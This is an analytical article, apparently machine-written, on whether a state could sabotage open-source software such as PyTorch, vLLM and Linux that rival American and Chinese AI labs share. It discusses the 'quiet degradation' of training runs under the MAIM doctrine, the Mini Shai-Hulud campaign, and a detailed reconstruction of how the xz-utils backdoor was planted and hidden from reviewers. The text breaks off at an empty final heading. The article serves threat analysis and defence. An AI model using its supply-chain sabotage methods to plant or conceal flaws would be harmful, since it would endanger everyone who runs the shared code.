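# Open-source software that rival AI projects share: could a state sabotage it, and would it dare?

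## How open-source code reaches an AI project, and why a state might tamper with it

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) reports that more than 90 percent of proprietary software contains at least one open-source component. Many AI developers train their models with PyTorch, an open-source library that does the mathematics of neural networks, on servers that run the open-source operating system Linux. American and Chinese projects download much of the same code. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI work could therefore try to hide a flaw in code the rival will choose to install, but the state's own projects may install it too.

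The *upstream* of a piece of open-source software is the public project where people write and release it. Everyone who takes code from there is *downstream*, including Linux distributions, companies and AI projects. A *maintainer* has authority to accept changes into an upstream and publish its releases. The *build system* automatically turns source code into the packages users install, and most users handle only those packages.

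### From a proposal to a training cluster

Suppose an engineer finds a way to speed up one of PyTorch's calculations. She posts the change as a pull request, a public proposal that anyone may make on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to PyTorch's *Typical Pull Request Workflow* (2023), someone from the team checks the proposal within two American working days and assigns reviewers. Automated tests run on the new code, and if one fails, the reviewer will probably ask for changes. Under PyTorch's governance rules, one approval from a maintainer with authority over the code is then enough to merge it into the project. Substantial changes need a public discussion first.

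Module maintainers each look after one part of PyTorch. Core maintainers oversee them and can veto their decisions, and a lead core maintainer settles what the core group cannot. The project gives these positions to individuals with a record of good contributions, and the positions belong to them rather than to their employers. PyTorch (2026) publicly lists the maintainers' names, part by part.

Code passes through more layers to reach the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *How the development process works*, part of the kernel's documentation, a typical release takes in about 13,000 sets of changes. Only Linus Torvalds can merge them into the main version, and he cannot read them all. Of the more than 9,500 patches in one release, he chose 112 himself. The rest came through maintainers of the kernel's subsystems, who in turn accept work from other maintainers below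 them. Most of these maintainers also have day jobs, and each generally trusts the ones below not to send bad code, an arrangement the developers call a "chain of trust".

Merged code then waits for a release. The PyTorch project closed version 2.12 to new features on 10 April 2026 (PyTorch, 2026). Between 13 and 15 April, it split off a release branch, a separate copy of the code that receives only selected fixes. The build system used that branch to produce a trial version, called a release candidate, for Windows, Linux and macOS and for several makers' chips. Publication was scheduled for 13 May, so a change that just made the deadline would reach the public about a month later.

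Other organisations then repackage the result. Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, keeps its own copy of the PyTorch source, including PyTorch's instructions for making a release. Chip makers and cloud companies offer ready-made images, which bundle everything a server needs to start training. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.12 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260718* (2026) combines PyTorch 2.12 with the Ubuntu distribution and a Linux kernel. Alibaba Cloud's *training-nv-pytorch 26.03* (2026) gives Chinese customers PyTorch 2.10 along with other open-source tools that split a training job across many chips. Some code reaches users before its official release, as in NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06*, which contains a pre-release snapshot of version 2.13. Engineers at an AI project load an image like these, or one they assemble from the same upstream sources, onto a training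 cluster, a large group of AI chips working on one job. This brings in the faster calculation along with everything else that anyone merged, built or packaged along the way.

Different people can alter the code at each of these points. An industry specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) lists the points in order, with a known example for each.

| Stage | Who can alter the code there | Example from SLSA |
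|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | A contributor whose change passes review, or anyone with direct write access | A contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor |
| Storage of the source | Administrators of the server that holds the code, or an intruder on it | An intruder on the PHP language project's server inserted two malicious changes |
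| Build | Whoever controls the build system | An implant at the software company SolarWinds added malicious behaviour during each build |
| Publication | Anyone with the credentials to upload a release | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file at Codecov, a code-testing company |
| Distribution and repackaging | Operators of download sites; distributions, chip makers and cloud companies | A researcher ran copies of several popular download sites and could have served malicious packages from them |
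| Use | The AI project's own staff, or an intruder on its systems | Attackers can log in with default passwords that nobody changed |

Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the SolarWinds implant, because it was added later, during the build. According to SLSA, a weakness anywhere in the supply chain leaves users unsure whether the code they run is the code somebody checked.

Where the tampering happens also determines who is affected. A change to one cloud company's image reaches that company's customers, while a change to PyTorch itself reaches everyone who updates, on both sides of any rivalry. A saboteur who works upstream can reach a target without breaking into it, but loses much of the control over who receives the flaw.

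### Why people call it a commons

A commons is a resource that many people share and nobody can easily fence off, such as a village pasture. Each herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so the herders together overgraze it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. *Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022) counts open-source projects as a digital commons, but one that fails when too many people use the software without helping to maintain it. The extra use itself does no harm, because each new user simply makes another copy.

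Open-source projects are often short of people to maintain them. "Software is not worn out by being run", as *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) puts it, but its maintainers can burn out. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 16 percent of which had lost their developers. New people revived 128 of those projects, and 187 stayed abandoned. Companies contribute to the problem. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), a survey of organisations that govern themselves through blockchain software, describes institutions free-riding on open-source volunteers much as individuals do, and burnout among key maintainers is one result. PyTorch is well staffed, but a training cluster also runs many smaller, little-known libraries, and a project with one tired maintainer may accept a stranger's help without asking many questions.

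When only a few people maintain software that many others use, the damage from a flaw spreads widely. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the example of OpenSSL, an encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from servers. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. A flaw planted deliberately in the same place would have spread just as widely.

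Lohn's image of a poisoned well fits tampering better than the pasture does. Overgrazing is a side effect of ordinary use, and herders can see the grass thinning, whereas tampering is deliberate and can look like routine maintenance. A single change can spoil the code for every user at the next update. The comparison with a well is still inexact in two ways. Whoever poisoned the code knows where the flaw is and can try to avoid it. And once somebody finds the flaw, the maintainers can publish a corrected version, which reaches everyone the same way the flaw did.

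### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

The best-known argument that states will do this comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They consider a state racing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power and leave its rivals at its mercy. The rivals lose either way, so they have reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has reason not to try to build superintelligence.

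They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their March 2025 proposal, they argued that the AI superpowers were already in this standoff, because sabotaging an AI project is easier than protecting one. Critics dispute whether it would be stable.

MAIM includes a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or hacking employees' phones. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with data or models, or hackers "quietly degrade the training process" so that the finished AI performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

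The claim about quiet degradation matters most here, but it has little support. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but they give no case of anyone degrading a training run. Their main argument is that the victim may blame bad luck, because training runs differ from one another and are hard to predict even without bugs. This seems right, but the same unpredictability will make it hard for the attacker to tell whether the sabotage worked.

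Their examples of cyberattack include poisoning training data, corrupting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and interfering with the software that handles faulty chips. They don't mention tampering with upstream open-source code, which could be a way to do some of these things. Unlike a break-in at a single data centre, though, such tampering could affect the attacker's own projects, because they may use the same code.

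In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar world, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In this world, AI progress stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with one another, and some may carry out the threat. For this to last, AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet open enough for rival states to see what they are doing and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher are less confident than Hendrycks and colleagues, and doubt that anyone can count on such a balance. Shared code complicates it further, because a project can guard its own buildings and networks closely and still import new software from strangers every few weeks.

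A government might be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI project even if it doesn't believe in superintelligence. A lead in AI could bring the rival economic and military advantages well short of a monopoly, and states have considered drastic steps to stop rivals from catching up or getting ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. A state with this simpler motive would only want to slow its rival, preferably without the rival knowing why, so it would not need to announce a threat or deter anybody.

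### Stealing, gaining access and degrading

Discussions of cyberattacks on AI projects often conflate aims that have little in common. A thief wants to copy a rival's model weights, research results or passwords, and the rival can carry on with its own copy. A thief of model weights even benefits if the rival's project goes well, because a better model is worth more to steal. In an example of ordinary crime that Lohn describes, the tired developer of event-stream, an open-source library with two million downloads a week, handed it over to another volunteer, who altered it to steal Bitcoin from the users of one digital wallet.

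Gaining access means getting a way into a system for later use, for example through a backdoor, a hidden function that gives its author access or control. Attackers who broke into the network-equipment company Juniper added a secret password to its code and weakened its encryption so that they could read protected traffic. Lohn reports that investigators have attributed the operation to China. The xz-utils backdoor of 2024, hidden in a compression library that many Linux systems use, also provided access. Access by itself does no harm, and whoever has it may later steal, sabotage or do nothing.

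Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project's progress or results. Lohn's example is NotPetya, Russian malware that spread through the software supply chain and did more costly damage than any earlier cyberattack. That damage was obvious, so the case doesn't suggest that a saboteur could easily degrade a training run in secret. To do that, the saboteur would need to cause enough damage to matter but little enough to pass for bad luck.

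*Superintelligence Strategy* puts stealing model weights on the same rung of its example ladder as covert attacks on training runs. That may be reasonable as a guide to how provocative the acts are, because both are secret intrusions, but their effects differ. Stealing the weights speeds up the thief and leaves the rival about where it was, while degrading a training run slows the rival and gives the attacker nothing to use. Criminals and intelligence services have used tampered software to steal many times, but those thefts are therefore only weak evidence about whether a government could make a rival's AI worse.

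A government considering sabotage would have to answer four questions. Could it get a flaw in shared code past the reviewers, the build system and the packagers? Would the flaw hurt the rival's AI project enough to matter? Would somebody find it? Would it also hurt the state that planted it?

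## Which software rival AI projects share

A flaw in open-source code can directly hurt the state that planted it only if that state's own projects run the same code. American and Chinese laboratories disclose some of the software they run in the reports that accompany new models. They disclose more about the software closest to the model's mathematics than about the operating system beneath it, so it is less certain which of the lower layers they share.

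### What the laboratories say they run

PyTorch is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used PyTorch and NVIDIA H100 chips to train both models, whose weights it released to the public. The larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek relies on PyTorch too for its training framework, it wrote in *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a later technical report, describes how the company's training code saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them later. The code uses TorchFX, a part of PyTorch, to work out which calculations to repeat. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also builds on PyTorch to train and run models for its cloud customers, according to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the project.

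Google is the main documented exception. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names JAX, its own open-source library for the same kind of mathematics, and ML Pathways, its system for spreading work across many chips, which Google also makes. In August 2026 a card from Google DeepMind (2026) for newer speech-translation models still referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for software details. In this layer, OpenAI's published models have more in common with DeepSeek's than with Google's, so the divide doesn't follow the national border.

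A framework such as PyTorch does its arithmetic by running GPU kernels, short programs that each do one piece of work on an AI chip and are unrelated to the Linux kernel. Engineers can write these kernels in Triton, OpenAI's open-source language, which has its own compiler. OpenAI used Triton kernels to train the gpt-oss models.

DeepSeek relied less on PyTorch's ready-made operations, which would have required hundreds of small steps in its V4 model. Its engineers replaced most of these steps with larger kernels written in TileLang, another open-source language. They also replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices, with their own DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS could not guarantee identical results for the same input at different positions in a batch. By September 2026, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers of the company's newer model ran with only 15 kernels while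 reading a prompt and 11 while writing an answer. Many of these kernels come from DeepSeek's own libraries.

DeepSeek writes its own kernels but still relies on shared code. TileLang's compiler calls Z3, a logic checker developed at Microsoft Research, and the code it generates uses part of TVM, another open-source compiler project. DeepSeek also publishes DeepGEMM, which American projects can adopt. If they do, the two sides will again have more code in common.

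Rival projects also share serving software, which runs a finished model for its users. DeepSeek built its serving engine on vLLM, an open-source program, and Alibaba Cloud uses both vLLM and a similar program called SGLang. The vLLM team reported in 2026 that DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, runs the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 on vLLM. PyTorch's 2025 list of SGLang supporters includes xAI, NVIDIA and LinkedIn from the United States, and iFlytek, Meituan and 01.AI from China. Support might mean money, staff or use, so the list is weaker evidence of use than a laboratory's own report.

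A training run may also depend on serving software. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from how they score, and a serving engine can generate those answers.

### The layers underneath

Most AI developers write in the programming language Python and install packages written by other people. Those packages often depend on others, which have dependencies of their own. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for working with language models, compared with 14 for Requests, a common package for fetching web pages. They also compared Python packages from 50 popular machine-learning projects and 50 popular Linux projects, and found that no package in the Linux group had more than 150 dependencies.

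Two laboratories that both install Transformers will also share the many smaller packages that it depends on, which neither chose individually. Transformers also ties its users to PyTorch, which became its default framework in version 5 (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). A full comparison would need each project's complete package list, and laboratories have little reason to publish one.

Linux use is harder to compare between individual laboratories. AWS supplies PyTorch on Ubuntu, while Huawei started a Chinese distribution, openEuler. Ubuntu and openEuler both contain the Linux kernel, though each distribution's developers choose which version to use and make their own changes. Distributions also include small file-compression libraries, usually from the same few open-source projects, so these libraries are probably among the most widely shared components. Which versions particular laboratories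 run on their training clusters is unknown.

| Component | Who governs it | Documented American users | Documented Chinese users | Chinese variant or alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Linus Torvalds and the subsystem maintainers; each distribution governs its own packages | Customers of AWS's PyTorch image | Users of openEuler; individual laboratories unknown | openEuler |
| Compression libraries | Each library's own maintainers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
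| Python packages | Each package's own maintainers | OpenAI, through PyTorch; full list unknown | DeepSeek, through PyTorch; full list unknown | Unknown |
| PyTorch | Individual maintainers decide on code; the PyTorch Foundation sets wider policy | OpenAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Huawei's adapter for its Ascend chips; MindSpore and PaddlePaddle as alternatives |
| JAX | Google | Google | Unknown | Unknown |
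| Triton | OpenAI leads development; formal rules unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown; DeepSeek writes most of its kernels in TileLang |
| vLLM | Its own maintainers, under the PyTorch Foundation | DigitalOcean | DeepSeek (altered copy), Alibaba | DeepSeek's private engine |
| SGLang | Its own developers; formal rules unknown | xAI, NVIDIA and LinkedIn, as supporters | Alibaba; iFlytek, Meituan and 01.AI, as supporters | Unknown |

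"Unknown" in the table means that the component may or may not be in use. With that caution, the two sides seem most alike at the bottom of the software stack, in the Linux kernel and the small libraries around it. PyTorch comes next, and the evidence for it is much better. The laboratories differ most in their GPU kernels and in the chips that run them.

The Chinese variants also differ in how independent they are. openEuler still contains the Linux kernel, and Huawei's adapter still needs PyTorch, so both can inherit a flaw from upstream. MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, replaces PyTorch and so could be unaffected by a flaw in it, but its users still need an operating system and other common packages.

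### The same name can mean different code

DeepSeek's serving engine began as an early version of vLLM but has diverged far from it. The company kept a fork, a separate copy that its own engineers change. When DeepSeek described the engine publicly, the fork was more than a year old and so closely tied to the company's models and internal systems that DeepSeek decided not to publish all of it. Any flaw in vLLM when DeepSeek copied it would have been copied too, but a flaw added to vLLM later would reach the fork only if DeepSeek's engineers brought over the change that contained it.

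Projects that use the ordinary release may still run different versions. Many pin their software, staying on a chosen version until engineers have tested a newer one. AWS's image has PyTorch 2.12 and Alibaba Cloud's has 2.10, so a flaw that first appeared in 2.11 could be in the American image but not the Chinese one. The images date from different months, though, so the gap may only reflect when each company last updated. Customers on the older version could still receive the flaw with their next update.

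Different chips need different code even when the framework is the same. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method for overlapping calculation with the movement of data between chips. DeepSeek tested it on both NVIDIA chips and Huawei's Ascend chips and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives for general use, though the test does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips. The version it published works with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. A mistake in that CUDA code would not affect Ascend chips, which would never run it, so a laboratory with both kinds of chip could be exposed only on its NVIDIA cluster.

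None of this makes either side safe. Forks and old versions can keep out a flaw newly added to the original project, but they can also preserve one that the original project has since removed. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened.

### Putting a number on overlap

Overlap is the share of the attacker's own critical software that comes from the upstream source it tampers with. A government could in principle calculate this share, but it would first have to decide how much weight to give each component.

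PyTorch's share of a laboratory's software depends on how it is measured. Suppose a laboratory uses 300 packages, including PyTorch, and has written its own kernels for 80 percent of the arithmetic in training, leaving the rest to PyTorch. PyTorch is then about 0.3 percent of the packages but does 20 percent of the arithmetic. If it also coordinates every step of training, it is involved in 100 percent of the run.

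The best way to measure how much software rival projects share depends on where the flaw is. A flaw in the code that coordinates a run could affect a laboratory even if it had written its own kernels, but a flaw in a single arithmetic routine would not affect a laboratory that had replaced that routine. A count of shared packages is the easiest measure to produce but probably the least useful, because a flaw in one small library can stop everything that depends on it.

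Public download figures are also unreliable. Lohn collected them in March 2021 from PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. TensorFlow, Google's older framework, had about 4 million downloads a month, PyTorch had 15,798, and PaddlePaddle, a Chinese framework, had 4,283. Lohn warned that the figures left out other download sites. The PyTorch figure is also implausibly low, and it probably missed nearly everyone who used PyTorch because the real package on PyPI is called "torch".

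Rivals may also depend on the same software to different degrees. A government whose laboratories had all moved to a domestic framework would depend little on PyTorch, even if its rival depended on it completely. Fear of harming its own projects would then restrain that government from sabotaging PyTorch much less than it restrained the rival. A government can ask its own laboratories what software they run, but it would have to spy on its rival's laboratories or guess, so it may know the risk to itself better than the damage it could do.

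### Chinese and American firms write the code together

PyTorch began at Facebook, now Meta, but firms from both countries now help run the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) also hosts vLLM; DeepSpeed, which helps train large models across many chips; and Ray, which distributes computing work between machines. Under the Linux Foundation's membership agreement, companies must belong to the Linux Foundation before they can join the PyTorch Foundation, and changes to the PyTorch Foundation's charter need the parent's approval.

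Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*. Alibaba Cloud followed in May 2026, according to Mitchell's *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member* (2026). That September, at a conference in Shanghai, the foundation presented Alibaba Cloud as a new member, along with the chip maker Cambricon and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon as Platinum members and Ant Group as a Gold member.

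Platinum members of the PyTorch Foundation get one seat each on the governing board and the technical advisory council, according to Futurum's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties*. The board sets policy, bylaws and the foundation's mission. A seat does not carry the right to merge code, so membership is better evidence of a company's commitment to the project than of its ability to change the software.

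Futurum repeats the foundation's claim that more than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to its projects. The figure doesn't distinguish a company that corrected one typing error from one that employs a whole team, but it suggests that Chinese firms help write this software rather than just downloading an American product. Chip makers that contribute to vLLM include NVIDIA and AMD as well as Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. Each has a commercial reason to help, since customers are more likely to buy chips that already work with popular software.

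### Common exposure in practice: Mini Shai-Hulud

In spring 2026 a criminal campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud affected both OpenAI and software from Alibaba. Its malware stole developers' passwords and other credentials, then used some of them to publish more infected packages. Most of these packages were on npm, the main download site for packages written in the programming language JavaScript. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket dated the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspected a group called TeamPCP. Snyk, a competitor of Socket, also names TeamPCP in *Mini Shai-Hulud AntV npm Supply Chain Attack* but dates the campaign to September 2025.

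The malware reached OpenAI through TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, confirms that the malware affected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates as a precaution and asked everyone who used its Mac applications to update. It found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems, its intellectual property or users' data.

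The attackers reached packages linked to Alibaba later, on 19 May, when they used one maintainer's account to publish infected versions of the @antv packages, which draw charts and maps, and of many others. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* identifies AntV as Alibaba's data-visualisation suite. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counted 639 infected versions of 323 packages, published within about an hour. Snyk counted 637 versions, also of 323 packages, and estimated that the packages together had around 16 million downloads a week. Socket, which sells software for catching such packages, said it detected half of the versions within about 6.7 minutes of publication.

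The attackers altered Alibaba's packages six days after OpenAI's statement, so those packages were not the source of the malware on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI's employees had installed someone else's infected software, while the infected packages published under Alibaba's name could spread the malware to others. It is unknown whether the malware spread inside Alibaba. The campaign is good evidence that one group can compromise ordinary software used or published by AI companies in both countries within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage of a training run, because the attackers wanted credentials and the packages were mostly tools for building websites.

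Even within OpenAI, a device's exposure depended on a setting. The company had begun to make employees' devices wait before installing newly published packages, but the two infected devices did not yet have that setting. OpenAI says the setting would have blocked the download.

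## The xz-utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, with a library called liblzma that lets other programs do the same. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. The format made files about 30 percent smaller than the older gzip did, and developers began using it to compress source code, Linux kernel images and much else. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Collin maintained it alone for years, on his own time.

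Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan won Collin's trust, took charge of the project's releases and hid a backdoor in two of them. Unlike the thieves behind Mini Shai-Hulud, Jia Tan got legitimate access by doing useful work for more than a year.

### A helpful stranger and two impatient users

Jia Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a file of settings for text editors. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem in the build. Russ Cox found in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) that these early patches seem harmless even in hindsight. Collin merged the first change under Jia Tan's name or email address in February 2022. The account wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

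An early patch outside xz-utils looks worse. In 2021 the same account replaced a function in libarchive, another compression library, with a variant that programmers had long known was less secure. Nobody noticed at the time, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

In April 2022 a user called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the xz mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's other patches. On 19 May a user called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future.

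The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest in the project. Collin answered that he had not, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

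Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that their email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox concludes that somebody probably created the two identities to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. *Closing the Chain* (2025) also describes them as suspected fake accounts. An unknown address proves little by itself, since some people keep a separate one for mailing lists. But more untraceable accounts appeared in 2024 and recommended the infected release, which is hard to explain innocently.

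It is less clear how much the pressure mattered, because Collin mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before most of the hostile messages arrived. He was short of time and had one reliable helper, so he might have handed over some authority anyway.

### The handover

By September 2022 Jia Tan was announcing plans for the next major release. In December the account merged changes directly into the project for the first time. Collin published version 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan published 5.4.2 on 18 March, almost 17 months after the first patch.

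Jia Tan then gained influence over how outsiders might notice a problem. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, automatically tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual input. Two days after publishing xz 5.4.2, Jia Tan changed the service's settings so that reports about xz would go to Jia Tan. In July the account disabled one feature of xz during those tests. Hans Jansen, a contributor with no other presence online, had submitted the feature a few weeks earlier, and the backdoor later depended on it. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* interprets disabling it as a way to reduce outside visibility, while Cox thinks it may have been innocent by itself.

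In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's web page to GitHub. The Jia Tan account, which could already accept changes, publish releases and receive bug reports, could now also edit the page where people looked for news of the software. According to the Tukaani Project's *xz backdoor*, Collin's own statement about the case, he was still the only person with access to the main website and to his own copy of the source.

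### A backdoor in two parts

Developers can get the source code of a project like xz in two forms. The public repository records every change and who made it. The maintainer also publishes a release archive, a single file that contains the source and extra files that help build it on other computers. Maintainers generate many of these extra files when they make the release, so the archive and the repository often differ for good reasons. Distributions commonly build their packages from the archive.

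Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. On 23 February 2024 the account added most of it to the repository, disguised as sample files for testing. Testing a compression library requires deliberately damaged or odd files, and xz's documentation had long explained that people had made many of them by hand, so there was no readable source to check. The instruction that turned the samples into working code was in an altered build script, which Jia Tan put only in the release archive for version 5.6.0, published the next day.

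Someone who read the repository would therefore have found only inert data. To find the backdoor in the archive, they would have had to notice changes to one script among many standard ones. Collin later decided to leave the sample files in the project's history because they were harmless without the script.

Jia Tan also tampered with ordinary readable code. On 28 February the account submitted a change with a small typo that silently disabled a protective feature in the xz program. The project's records list Collin as the person who merged it, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo. The typo's purpose remains unclear, but an experienced maintainer seems to have looked at a harmful change and let it through.

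The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a server over a network. When a distribution built its xz package from the archive, the script added hidden code to liblzma that changed how sshd checked logins. The attacker, who held a matching private key, could then run any command on the server without logging in.

This worked only on some Linux systems, partly because the original login program, sshd, does not use the compression library liblzma. Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and some others modify sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so their sshd did not load liblzma.

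Other limits were deliberate. The script acted only on the most common type of server processor, and only when somebody was building a package in one of the two main formats that Linux distributions use. A developer who downloaded the archive and built it by hand would therefore have got a clean library. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the backdoor public, Freund (2024) suggested that the packaging condition was probably there to hinder investigators.

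### Half a second

Gentoo users reported crashes in version 5.6.0 on the day of its release, apparently because of an ordinary bug in the feature that Jansen had contributed. On 4 March, developers of Red Hat's distributions saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor caused these errors. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, replaced the sample files the next day and released version 5.6.1.

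A change to systemd also threatened the backdoor. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, to reduce its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and it would have disabled the backdoor in any distribution that adopted it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that Jia Tan hurried for this reason. Jia Tan pressed a Fedora developer to adopt 5.6.0, and in late March Jansen and other unknown users asked Debian to take 5.6.1, which it did on 27 March.

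Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was using Debian's unstable version, which receives new packages first. Over several weeks he had noticed Valgrind errors and logins that used unusually large amounts of processor time. In the comparison he published, an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the infected one. The login was slower because the backdoor searched the program's memory for the function it was designed to replace.

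Freund noticed the delay by chance, but he needed skill to explain it. The slowdown disappeared when he started sshd by hand, apparently because the backdoor was designed to hinder analysis. He worked out which conditions brought it back and recorded the processor's activity to see where the normal and slow versions differed. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, and later found that the problem was upstream. He said he was not a security researcher or an expert in reverse engineering. Freund said the discovery required "a lot of coincidences", according to CyberScoop's *Supply chain attack sends shockwaves through open-source community*.

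Valgrind produced errors caused by the backdoor more than three weeks before the backdoor was discovered. Jia Tan, the trusted maintainer who received the complaints, could explain them away. CyberScoop says that no security technology found and stopped the attack, which is true of the final discovery but understates what the tools detected.

Freund told Debian and a private mailing list for distribution developers about the backdoor on 28 March 2024. He did not report it to the xz project, because someone there seemed to be involved. He posted his findings publicly the next day.

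### How far it had spread

The infected releases had reached test versions and rolling distributions, which update software continuously instead of in numbered releases. They had not reached the main stable versions that most companies run on their servers.

| Distribution | Where an infected release had arrived | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Unstable version from 26 February; testing version from 5 March | Went back to an older release on 28 March; began rebuilding its build machines two days later |
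| Fedora | Rawhide, its rolling version, and the Fedora 40 beta | Red Hat announced the problem on 29 March |
| openSUSE | Tumbleweed, its rolling version | Went back to an older release |
| Ubuntu | Development version of 24.04 | Delayed the beta by a week and rebuilt every package |
| Arch Linux | Its ordinary rolling version, where sshd did not load liblzma | Began building xz from the public repository on 28 March |

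Ubuntu 24.04, the version on which AWS built the PyTorch image described earlier, came close to shipping with the backdoor. On 28 March, the day before the public warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor could have been in the finished version a few weeks later.

Version 5.6.0 was released 848 days, or about two years and four months, after the first patch. The backdoor then survived for 34 days before Freund's public post, so each of those days took about 25 days of preparation. That ratio probably makes the operation look more successful than it was, because the attacker needed to get the backdoor into stable releases of Linux distributions to reach most servers, and never did. LWN reported soon afterwards that nobody appeared to have exploited it. However, the 848 days measure elapsed time rather than labour, and much of the early work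 was small.

Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024, but in August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made software environments. Some were Debian's own images, which its developers kept as historical records and advised against using.

Jia Tan also contributed to libarchive. CyberScoop reports that the security company NetRise found the account's libarchive contributions in at least 180 instances of firmware, the built-in software of devices such as network equipment. Those contributions may be harmless, since Jia Tan needed a record of real work to be convincing.

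### Who was Jia Tan?

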